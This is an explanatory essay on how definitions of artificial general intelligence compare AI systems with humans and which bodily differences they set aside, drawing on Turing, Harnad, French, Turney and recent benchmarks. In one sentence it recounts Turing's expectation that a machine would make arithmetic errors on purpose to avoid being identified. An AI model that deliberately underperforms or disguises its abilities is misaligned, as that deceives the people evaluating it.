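# Comparing AI with the average human: definitions of artificial general intelligence and the biological differences they set aside

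## What definitions of AGI compare, and what "modulo biological differences" means

One common kind of definition describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can do at least as wide a range of tasks as the average human, modulo biological differences. This wording is shorthand and has no standard source. Researchers and companies phrase the idea in many ways, but most versions compare an AI system with some group of humans across a range of tasks, often with a clause or word added so that lacking a human body doesn't count against the system.

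When OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, it said that AGI might already be here or be very close. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that machines met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lack faculties that others require. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

### The sentence, word by word

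"Can do" leaves open whether a system must manage a task immediately or may learn it first. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions by this distinction and by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The distinction also affects what we count people as able to do, since most adults have never driven a forklift but most could learn.

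Definitions say "at least" human-level because nobody expects a machine to match humans exactly. Grace (2015) pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if an AI system's skills improve at different rates, it will be far better than people at some of them by the time it has the full human set. For example, a "human-level" system built in 2015 would have been much better than any person at arithmetic.

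"As wide a range" can be read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, the machine must handle as many kinds of task as the person, but not necessarily the same kinds. On the strict reading, it must do everything the person can. A system that designs proteins but cannot follow a quarrel between two friends might meet the loose standard but would fail the strict one. Most published definitions are closer to the strict reading but soften it with "most" or "pretty much any".

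Comparing AI with "the average human" sets the bar for AGI below expert level. A 2025 blog post, *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, argues that a definition almost no one meets is flawed, because people are the standard example of general intelligence. But "the average human" could mean either a real person of middling ability or a composite who gets the median result on every task. Nearly every real adult has some skill that most other adults lack, such as a trade or a musical instrument, while the composite has none.

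In arithmetic, two whole numbers are equal "modulo 12" when they differ by a multiple of 12. For example, 14 and 2 are equal modulo 12, which is why the hour hand of a clock points to the same place at 14:00 and 2:00. Carl Friedrich Gauss introduced the word into mathematics in 1801, and mathematicians have since also used it more loosely, to mean roughly "ignoring". In this sense, A is the same as B modulo C if C accounts for all the differences between them. Two drafts of a letter are identical modulo spelling, for instance, if they differ only in spelling.

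Under the biological qualification, a judge ignores gaps that exist only because the machine has no human body, such as an inability to smell a gas leak. Forgetting the earlier parts of a long conversation still counts against a system, even though people remember with biological tissue. "Biological" has to mean the body apart from the brain, because otherwise the qualification would excuse every failure of thought and the definition would be empty.

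The loose sense of "modulo" is less precise than the arithmetical one. Anyone who knows that the modulus is 12 can check whether two numbers are equivalent, but there is no agreed list of biological differences, and the choice of list can change the verdict. Suppose a judge sets ten tasks, and a person manages eight and a machine seven, so the machine falls short. Two of the machine's three failures were smelling spoiled milk and telling silk from polyester by touch, both of which the person managed. If the judge excludes those two tasks as biological, the person has done six of the remaining eight and the machine seven, so the machine comes out ahead.

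### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how wide a range of tasks a system can do to a stated standard, and depth is how well it does a given task. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, call the pair generality and performance, and they define generality by way of performance, as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level. One simple way to put this in symbols is to let T be the collection of tasks, s(x) the system's score on task x, and q(x) the score that counts as good enough. Then:

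breadth = (number of tasks in T with s(x) ≥ q(x)) ÷ (number of tasks in T)

As q rises, the same system's breadth shrinks or stays the same, so its breadth can only be stated for a chosen depth.

The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human but does nothing else. A pocket calculator is similarly good at long division and limited to arithmetic. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but, as Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) noted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, it could not apply that skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. All three have far more depth than an ordinary person at chess or division, but almost no breadth. The same person can, in one afternoon, fill in a tax form, follow a recipe, notice that a colleague is annoyed and learn the rules of an unfamiliar card game.

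Early language models, by contrast, would attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that these models were already AGI, because generality was the property that mattered. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general in a useful sense. In the formula, this is a disagreement about q, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set low and Morris and colleagues set higher.

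Breadth also comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues classify systems as either narrow or general. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who objected to the two-way split and proposed five levels. A system at their top level can do all human cognitive tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is weak next to a modern chess program. They conclude that humans are specialists in what evolution required of them, and feel general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder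 and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of any of these. They may well be right, but this is mostly an objection to the word "general". We can still ask whether a machine has a person's range of abilities, whether or not that range is large in any absolute sense.

### How the wording changed

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a paper about weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include managing a mine and flying an aeroplane. The definition leaves out the body without comment, because the machine is meant to replace a brain.

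Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. It became the title of a 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. They define an AGI as having some self-understanding and self-control, solving complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learning to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. This definition doesn't mention humans. The version that spread was plainer. Morris and colleagues report that Legg and Goertzel described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, without specifying which tasks or which people.

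In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test" that makes no exception for biological differences. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. His sample of 22 job titles, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes paralegal, proofreader and geographer, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. By a rough count eight of the 22 are mostly manual, so a system with no body could score at most 14 out of 22, or 64 per cent. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too hard, and answered that humans do all of those jobs.

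*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, reports that Nilsson changed his test from jobs that machines have actually taken over to jobs that they are able to take over, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI also found the test slightly unfair, since probably no single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations. The test is far from a comparison with "the average human" because it measures one machine against a whole workforce. Adams and colleagues still adopted Nilsson's goal, but the passage they quote from him makes it less demanding. He wanted "educable" systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, and such systems need not know every job from the start.

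OpenAI's 2018 charter keeps the link to paid work but drops the job list, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Matching humans is therefore not enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means. It also doesn't mention the body, so read literally it includes nursing and plumbing, although Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means this, given that the company closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser description, systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

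Surveys of expert opinion needed a definition that respondents could apply. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used the same term but set a stricter standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also told respondents to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury. This exclusion closely resembles the biological qualification but is wider, because it also covers legal and social barriers, such as those to jury service, that a machine would still face if it had a body.

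Most of the latest definitions return to comparing cognitive abilities. Hassabis describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult but leaves out motor skills and touch.

In the table, "openly" means that the definition or the text around it explicitly excludes the body. "Silently" means that another word in the definition implies this exclusion, and "not at all" means that bodily work counts.

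| Definition | Which tasks | Which humans | Body excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shorthand sentence | Unspecified | The average human | Openly |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military operations that need human intelligence | None in particular; "the human brain" | Silently |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Paid jobs | Workers in each job | Not at all |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Complex problems, including new ones | None | Silently |
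| Legg and Goertzel, as Morris and colleagues report them | Cognitive tasks | People in general | Silently, through "cognitive" |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2016 | Most professions | A typical human | Not at all |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified | Silently, if at all |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Mostly adults with the relevant skill | Openly |
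| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024 | Every task | Human workers | Openly, with other advantages of being human |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Openly |

### "Cognitive", "non-physical" and "modulo biological differences"

The words "cognitive" and "non-physical" have much the same effect as the biological qualification. They exclude bodily tasks before anyone runs a test, while the qualification excuses particular failures afterward, based on their causes. In easy cases the outcome is the same. For example, either approach would avoid penalizing a language model for being unable to carry a sofa upstairs.

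In harder cases, papers differ on whether a task is cognitive or physical. Morris and colleagues use "cognitive tasks" to mean non-physical ones, which excludes controlling a limb. A later paper by Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, counts limb control as cognitive. Its ten cognitive faculties include perception, which covers sensory information from the environment, and generation, which covers motor movements as well as speech and text.

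Flying an aeroplane, which is on Gubrud's list, is physical in that something heavy moves through the air. But the difficulty lies mostly in perceiving and deciding, so a judge who goes by "cognitive" would probably include it. Failure couldn't be excused as a biological difference, because a computer can work the controls without hands. Judging a wine by its taste is also an act of perception, but a machine's failure at it could be excused because the machine has no tongue. Washing dishes is clearly excluded by "non-physical", but whether a failure at it is biological depends on whether the judge thinks it was fair to expect robot arms.

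Turing separated a person's physical capacities from their intellectual ones in 1950, before the term AGI existed. Separating them is still a choice. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that putting the mental above the physical is a judgement about which tasks have value, and that people who define AGI often present such judgements as technical matters.

### The choices a judge has to make

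*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) files definitions like the shorthand sentence under "task-breadth" and credits them with a real virtue: a judge can, in principle, list the tasks and measure performance on each. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) is much less forgiving. It argues that "human-level intelligence" defines nothing, since there is no standard distribution of tasks, no agreed way to add abilities together and no fixed budget of resources, and it calls the phrase a sociological comparison. That seems right about the bare phrase. It is less damaging to a comparison whose maker has filled in the blanks, and there are six of them to fill, preferably before the results come in:

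1. Whether to leave the body out at all, and for what reason.
2. Which differences count as biological. A missing nose is an easy case and missing hands are a harder one.
3. Which humans form the comparison group. The table alone offers typical humans, well-educated adults and the workers in each job.
4. Which tasks count towards breadth, and how much weight each carries.
5. What conditions the machine and the person work under, including instructions, time, tools and money. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* complains that task-breadth definitions count outputs and ignore what they cost.
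6. How to turn the results into a measure of breadth, and in particular whether great depth on some tasks can make up for failure on others.

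## Arguments for and against leaving the body out

The case for leaving the body out starts with the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is which. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing liked the game because it draws "a fairly sharp line" between people's physical and intellectual capacities. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, and although they may boast about their strength or charm, the interrogator cannot demand proof. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, even if chemists could one day make it perfectly.

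Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. So a judge who excludes running from the comparison because the machine has no legs should also give the machine no credit for abilities that come purely from its hardware, such as seeing in infrared or working in a vacuum.

Excluding physical tasks does not make the game even, though, because the machine still has to hide its ability at arithmetic, which Turing treats as an intellectual task. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is too low by 100. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but later in the paper he expects a machine to make such mistakes on purpose to avoid being identified. He accepted that the odds might be too heavily against the machine, since a man pretending to be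 a computer would fail at once. Definitions of AGI that require "at least" human performance remove this handicap.

Turing also noticed that physical and intellectual abilities are not fully separate. His examples of things sceptics said no machine would ever do included enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that could, but he granted that this inability contributes to others, such as the difficulty of a person and a machine being friends in the way two people are. He also guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of memory to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". He suspected that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions, which a sighted opponent can presumably draw on even when typing.

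### The alien, the vat and Stephen Hawking

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give a much-discussed recent defence of leaving the body out in a single paragraph of *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* which concludes that current language models are generally intelligent. Some critics hold that nothing can have general intelligence without a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and was no less intelligent for it. Chen and colleagues conclude that motor abilities are "separable from general intelligence".

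The examples rely on a distinction between what intelligence requires and what humans happen to have because of how they evolved. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports another of their examples, that an octopus can control its eight arms independently. Humans can't do anything similar, but as with Turing's aeroplane, nobody considers them less intelligent for it.

In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues change their definition halfway through their argument. They start by describing AGI as able to manage "almost all cognitive tasks" that people can. Story argues that this standard is already anthropocentric, so they are badly placed to accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for wanting to count human tasks that involve movement. He says the alien on the radio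 may well be intelligent, but it isn't an AGI by their definition because it lacks motor control, which he considers a core human cognitive ability. A blog reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), complains of a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

Story is right about the accusation of bias. It is less clear whether the alien fails the definition, because that depends on how one reads the words "cognitive" and "almost". Morris and colleagues take "cognitive" to exclude moving a limb, while Burnell and colleagues take it to include this. "Almost" matters because movement is only part of one of the ten faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list, so a system with no ability to move might still manage almost all of the rest.

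A definition that includes "modulo biological differences" from the start avoids Story's objection, because the exclusion is stated before anyone argues about a particular system. The exclusion still needs a justification, which the examples of the alien, the brain in a vat and Hawking are meant to provide.

### Three claims about bodies

"Intelligence needs a body" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another:

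1. Nothing can be intelligent while it has no body.
2. Nothing can become intelligent without a body, although it might lose the body later and stay intelligent.
3. Nothing can do everything that people do without a body.

Hawking's life bears only on the claim about being intelligent. He was 21 when doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease, so he had spent two decades walking and handling things, and he could still see and hear afterwards. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects to comparing him to a brain in a vat, because Hawking was an embodied person who pursued his own aims with some technological help. The objection is fair, but the example still gives a good reason to leave movement out. A test that counted walking and lifting would rate Hawking as less generally intelligent than most people, which hardly anyone believes.

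The brain in the vat is a weaker example. If it was taken from a person, it had a body while it was learning, just as Hawking did. If it grew in the vat, it is not obvious that people would call it intelligent before knowing what signals it had been getting.

The alien example has a similar problem, because listeners on Earth would know only that the alien was out of sight, and most would probably picture a creature with a body. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks it reasonable to read more into an alien's messages than into a computer's, because the alien presumably evolved somewhat as we did and no engineers built it. He also argues more broadly that a big enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without any intelligence. That argument counts against any attempt to infer intelligence from behaviour alone, and applies equally to a dexterous robot.

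Conner also offers a better reason for caring about bodies than the one Chen and colleagues attack. He suggests that general intelligence may require taking in feedback from an environment and adapting to it. He knows of no serious expert who thinks intelligence requires a *human* body, and points out that many people call some molluscs, such as the octopus, intelligent.

This seems plausible, but it doesn't show that a body is necessary. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can write and run programs, runs its program, reads the error message, changes a line and tries again. It gets feedback from its environment without having limbs. Turing made a similar point about teaching a machine that had no legs and perhaps no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, to show that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions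 by some means. Keller is a good example of learning without sight or hearing, but not of learning without a body, since her teacher spelled words into her hand.

### Harnad's robot

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1991) thought Turing's test left out too much, because people can do much more than type. He proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything real people can do among real objects and people, and nobody can tell its behavior from a person's. He did not ask for a human body. He thought looks hardly mattered, now that filmgoers had grown fond of tin robots, and he guessed that the robot would not need to match the brain's neurons and molecules either. In effect, Harnad also set aside some biological differences, such as the lack of skin, but he still required the robot to do what people do with their hands.

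He argues, in part, that a theory explaining only some of what people do is like a law of motion that covers only some motions. Endless such laws are possible, and most of them are wrong.

Harnad also argued that a speaker needs direct contact with things in the world to give words their meaning. Someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary in that language will go from one meaningless string of symbols to another forever, unless they already know what some of the words refer to. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" on the basis of "hearsay". He added that many species can move and handle things without having language, but he knew of none that has language without those abilities.

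Harnad believed that his robot would also escape the Chinese Room argument, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself following written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that his replies pass for a Chinese speaker's, although he understands none of them. Harnad argued that the same argument fails for seeing. To do everything a seeing robot does, Searle would have to take the place of its cameras and look at the objects, and then he really would see them. If this is right, it is a reason to think that a robot might have a mind even if a typing machine doesn't. But definitions of AGI based only on what a system can do don't depend on whether it has a mind.

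Larry Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, replied that the Total Turing Test threatens to exclude blind, deaf and paralysed people from the ranks of thinking things. Harnad had anticipated this objection and answered that it is wiser to model the normal case first. Hauser responded that there is no normal case. Every human has a poor sense of smell compared with a dog, most sighted people are hard of hearing compared with many blind people, and no individual can do most of the things that people can do. Harnad still has a good point that a mind may survive the loss of any one sense but not the loss of all of them, although a machine that answers questions does have at least one channel for input.

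Hauser's best argument is a dilemma. If Harnad is right that language depends on bodily abilities, a conversation by teletype already tests those abilities indirectly, and nobody needs to build the robot. If Harnad is wrong, clumsiness with objects is no evidence about whether the machine understands language. Either way, the typed test is enough to test language, though it doesn't measure how well anyone handles objects.

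Hauser also traces both tests back to Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Descartes thought a machine might do some things as well as people or better, but would inevitably fail at others. So the idea of comparing a machine with a very ordinary person and looking for things it can't do is much older than the computer.

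### Teddy bears, dry leaves and the smell of bread

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argued that Turing's line between the physical and the intellectual cannot be drawn, because bodily experience shapes judgements that look purely intellectual. His evidence is a set of games in which players rate things from 0 to 10, such as "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear or for a glamorous film star, dry leaves as hiding places, and pens as weapons. French would give dry leaves about 4, because children hide in heaps of them, although no definition of a leaf mentions this. An interrogator could survey people beforehand and then see which player's answers were closer to their average.

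French expected a machine that had not lived a human life to fail the Turing test. He asks the reader to imagine a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Cycling, wearing long trousers and getting down a crowded corridor would be very different for it, so its mental associations would differ from ours. Enough typed questions would reveal the difference, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence.

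French took this as an argument against counting the body, although it sounds like one in favour. He compares the Turing Test to a test for flight devised by islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly. They certify only what they cannot tell from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters fail. In the same way, he says, Turing's game tests for human intelligence, and a human background of experience is "definitely not necessary to intelligence in general". His later paper *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) adds that a stronger, bodily version of the test is pointless because the typed one is already too human-centred.

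In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), Peter Turney agreed that the test is too strict but showed that a program with no body could answer questions of this kind. He used a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. To rate radios as musical instruments, for example, his method counts the pages where "radios" appears within ten words of "musical instruments" and divides by the number of pages that mention radios. The item with the lowest ratio gets a 1, the item with the highest gets a 10, and the others fall in between in proportion.

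| Rated as musical instruments | Pages with both phrases | Pages with the item | Ratio | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana peels | 1 | 2,998 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| Radios | 1,253 | 1,006,207 | 0.0012 | 4 |
| Coconut shells | 5 | 1,880 | 0.0027 | 10 |

Turney's program rated "Flugly" 1 as a name for the film star and 10 as a name for the teddy bear, as French would have wanted. It also gave the smell of freshly baked bread a 10 and the smell of the ocean a 7. Turney fixed his rules before searching and allowed himself one attempt per question, and an informal survey suggested that the answers seemed human.

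Some of the scores rest on very little evidence. The film star's score came from a single page, about an advertising campaign by milk processors, which matched because it contained the word "Fluid". A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both got 5 by default because no page linked either with a nice or bad smell. The method was good enough as a proof of concept, and language models have since taken the idea of learning associations from text much further.

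Colleagues objected that Turney's program was not really disembodied, because people with bodies had written the web pages. Turney replied that text gives a machine indirect access to human experience, but that reading is no substitute for having a body. Both sides have a point, because someone had to smell bread for its smell to be described in text, but the machine could use that text without smelling bread itself.

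Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Johnson reports that in a Turing test by researchers at the University of California San Diego in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. French had written that only a computer that had experienced the world as we have could pass, and Harnad had strongly doubted that a machine could do it without robotic abilities. Both could answer that they had stricter tests in mind, since French's interrogator uses a survey and Harnad's can keep asking questions for a lifetime. Still, neither seems to have expected a machine to do this well from secondhand accounts of the world.

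Some roboticists argue that the body matters to intelligence. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, accepts that language models have by many measures passed Turing's test, but concludes that the test was wrong. It regards the models as sophisticated "calculators" for words and argues that language without a body is not a sufficient test of intelligence. In Duke University's *Can Intelligence Be Separated From the Body?*, Boyuan Chen (not the Chen of the *Nature* argument) doubts that robots are intelligent if they train before encountering the physical world. His claim is about how a machine becomes intelligent, and Turney's search engine doesn't refute it, because rating the smell of bread is very different from kneading dough.

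Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked for decades on the embodied approach, recalls that Turing also considered taking "a man as a whole" and replacing every part with machinery, including television cameras and microphones. At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing was still undecided about whether to start with an abstract activity like chess or to equip a machine with the best sense organs available and teach it English. He recommended trying both.

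### Locomotion and coffee

Goldfeder and colleagues object to the exclusion on different grounds. They fault Hassabis's "pretty much any cognitive task" partly because it seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion, and they say a definition that omits them is not general. They also cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test against Chen and colleagues. In this test, a machine must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

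This is a weak objection to the word "general", because Goldfeder and colleagues don't think the human range is general either, so putting locomotion back in would not satisfy them. Moravec's paradox, which they mention for another purpose, raises a more serious worry. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking, are difficult for computers, while some that people find hard, such as chess, turned out to be much easier for them. If so, Turing's rule, though even-handed in principle, helps the machine more than the person in practice, because excluding physical tasks mostly removes the ones machines are likely to do worst.

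One reason to keep the exclusion of the body narrow is that much of the difficulty of making coffee in a strange kitchen lies in working out where the cups might be and noticing that the kettle is empty. A machine without arms can be excused from lifting the kettle, but if it is shown the kitchen through a camera, it should still be able to suggest a sensible place to look for the milk, such as the fridge.

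### What the qualification commits a judge to

Dancing, giving blood and carrying a sofa all require a body of some kind. People add "modulo biological differences" to definitions of AGI for this reason.

Anyone who leaves the body out has to accept that something can be intelligent without a body. If having a body were part of being intelligent, a judge who excused the missing body would also be excusing missing intelligence. A judge could avoid the issue by measuring only the range of tasks and making no claim about intelligence, but then "AGI" would be the wrong name for the result. The view that intelligence doesn't require a body looks reasonable. Hawking's case supports it for movement, and Hauser's examples support it for single senses. The best argument on the other side is that intelligence needs feedback, but a machine can get feedback without limbs.

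Definitions that leave the body out don't have to settle whether a system can *become* intelligent without one. A system might learn in a robot and later run on a server without one, and the definitions would apply to it as they do to any other system. If bodily experience is indispensable and a system never had any, Hauser's dilemma suggests that the system will do badly at tasks that need only thought and words, so the judge will see it fail without a physical test.

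This works only if the judge counts those failures. Suppose a machine wrongly says that a wardrobe will go up a narrow staircase, and its defenders explain that it has never had to carry one. They may be right about the cause, but the machine didn't need arms to answer the question. The qualification should excuse a machine only when it lacks the body to perform a task. If it also excused a machine for lacking the experience a body would have given it, defenders could use it to excuse almost any error of judgement.

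## Deciding which differences to set aside

Few tasks are purely physical. To change a nappy, a carer needs hands, but also has to guess why the baby is crying and remember where the clean nappies are. A judge who wants to excuse a machine only for lacking a body has to separate the physical part of a task from the part that needs thought, and has to use the same rule for every machine.

### Five kinds of difference

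People put a gap between a person and a machine down to biology for at least five reasons:

1. The task consists in having a living body, like giving birth or donating blood.
2. The machine lacks a sense or a limb, so it can't smell, feel or grip.
3. People value the task because a human does it, as with jury service.
4. The person's body gets in the way, because people tire, sleep and take time to react.
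5. The machine lacks a mental ability that people owe to their brains, such as lasting memory or learning from a few examples.

A judge comparing AI with the average human can exclude giving birth and donating blood entirely. Many people can't donate blood, because of anaemia for example, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. Intelligence wouldn't help a machine do either task, because it would have to become a living thing first. Related tasks still count, such as planning a blood drive and persuading people to attend.

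When a machine lacks a sense or a limb, the judge should set aside only the sensing or moving. Burnell and colleagues distinguish carrying out an action from deciding which action to take. *A Definition of AGI* includes a question that tests only the decision and can be answered without hands. It shows a suitcase and asks which path the zipper should follow to close it.

Tasks that people value because a human does them are also fair to exclude, but not on biological grounds, since an artificial body wouldn't get a machine onto a jury. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* sets aside work whose value depends on a human doing it, such as certain types of art. The expert survey with the jury-service clause also includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints. Listing this exclusion separately is more honest than calling it biological. It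 should cover only the machine's lack of standing, because a machine can still attempt what jurors have to do, such as following days of testimony and noticing when two witnesses contradict each other.

Fatigue and the need for sleep put the person at a disadvantage, not the machine. A judge who excuses a machine for having no hands should, by the same principle, excuse a person for falling asleep after more than a day of watching a dial. Speed is harder to classify. Burnell and colleagues point out that it depends partly on thinking, since a good strategy leads to the answer sooner, and partly on hardware and network connections. They leave speed off their list of faculties but recommend measuring it on every task, which seems sensible.

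The qualification can't fairly cover the mental gaps, because "biological" has to mean the body apart from the brain. Memory is an especially odd gap to blame on biology, because *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the advantages of machines, which can already memorise large parts of the internet and whose memories engineers can copy without loss. Yet in October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories. A body would not have fixed this, because the model had no reliable way to keep what it learned one day for use days later.

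In Morris and colleagues' framework, physical skill adds to a system's generality but isn't required, while learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help are prerequisites. Burnell and colleagues count learning and memory as faculties, and say that a robust system should retain what it learns over time.

### Two tests for disputed tasks

Many tasks mix several of these kinds, and people will disagree about which part caused a failure. Two tests help to settle it:

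- The matched-person test: would a person with the same bodily lack, but an intact mind, also fail?
- The equipment test: does the gap remain once the machine has a suitable sensor or robot arm?

If a person with the same physical limitation as the machine also fails the task, and adding the missing equipment closes the gap, the difference is bodily and the judge sets it aside. If that person succeeds and the equipment doesn't help the machine, the failure is mental and counts. For example, someone with no sense of smell can't smell that a piece of fish is bad, and a machine with a gas sensor probably could, so the judge sets that task aside. The same person can plan a week of meals, and a gas sensor won't help a machine that plans them badly, so that failure counts.

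Nobody lacks a body altogether, so the judge has to match one lack at a time and choose the one that matters for the task. The matched person must have an "intact mind" so that a defender can't excuse a machine's forgetting by saying that a person without a hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories, would forget things too. Such a person has lost part of their mind as well as part of their body. The matched person may also use any workaround they think of. Someone who can't smell the fish will look at the date on the packet, and a machine should think of that too.

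The equipment has to supply a signal and leave the judging to the machine. A sensor can fairly report the gases coming off the fish, but if it flashes "rotten", it has done the task itself. The machine should also get some practice with the sensor, as a person would with a new prosthetic hand. But if engineers have to rebuild the model before it can use the sensor, they are testing a different system.

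The cleanest way to run the equipment test is to have a person operate the same equipment. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small wheeled robot that had a camera but no arms. Six language models took turns controlling it on six tasks related to delivering butter in an office, with five attempts at each. The robot's own software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance, so the models mainly had to plan, look and deal with people. Three people then controlled the robot through a web page, with the same tools and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building.

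The humans averaged 95 per cent, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40 per cent. Both used the same wheels and camera, so the robot's body can't explain the difference. In one task, the robot had to notice that the person it was looking for had left the spot marked on the map, and ask where they had gone. The humans always succeeded at this, while none of the models ever did.

Three operators is a small sample, and newer models have replaced all six models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The method is still good. It may even have been slightly unfair to the humans, because Sharrock and colleagues designed the controls to suit language models. They also tested a Google model trained specifically for reasoning about the physical world. Its score of 27 per cent gives little support to the idea that the others only needed more such training,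 although it may have been built on a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A missing sense doesn't always matter as much as people expect. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes setting 15 household challenges, 11 of which the company Physical Intelligence completed within months. Holson had assumed that spreading peanut butter and putting a key in a lock would need a sense of force, but the company's robots had none. He explains that a camera near the robot's fingers can show the rubber bending and the bread squashing, and the system can estimate the force from that. Lacking a sense of touch is therefore a much weaker excuse if another robot with similar arms and cameras can't spread peanut butter.

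These robots learned from demonstrations, in which a person steered the robot through a task hundreds of times. The person's success showed that the hardware was good enough for the task. Holson warns that the robots might still fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. These would be failures to carry a skill over to a new setting, and the judge should count them.

Sometimes the two tests give different results. Language models receive text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, and Burnell and colleagues link the models' trouble with spelling to the information this loses. One could call the trouble a defect in the machine's senses, since feeding in the letters one by one might fix it. But a blind person who has only ever heard a word can often spell it, so the failure counts under the matched-person test. It makes sense to count it in such cases,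 because the person shows that a mind can get round the obstacle.

### Twelve tasks sorted

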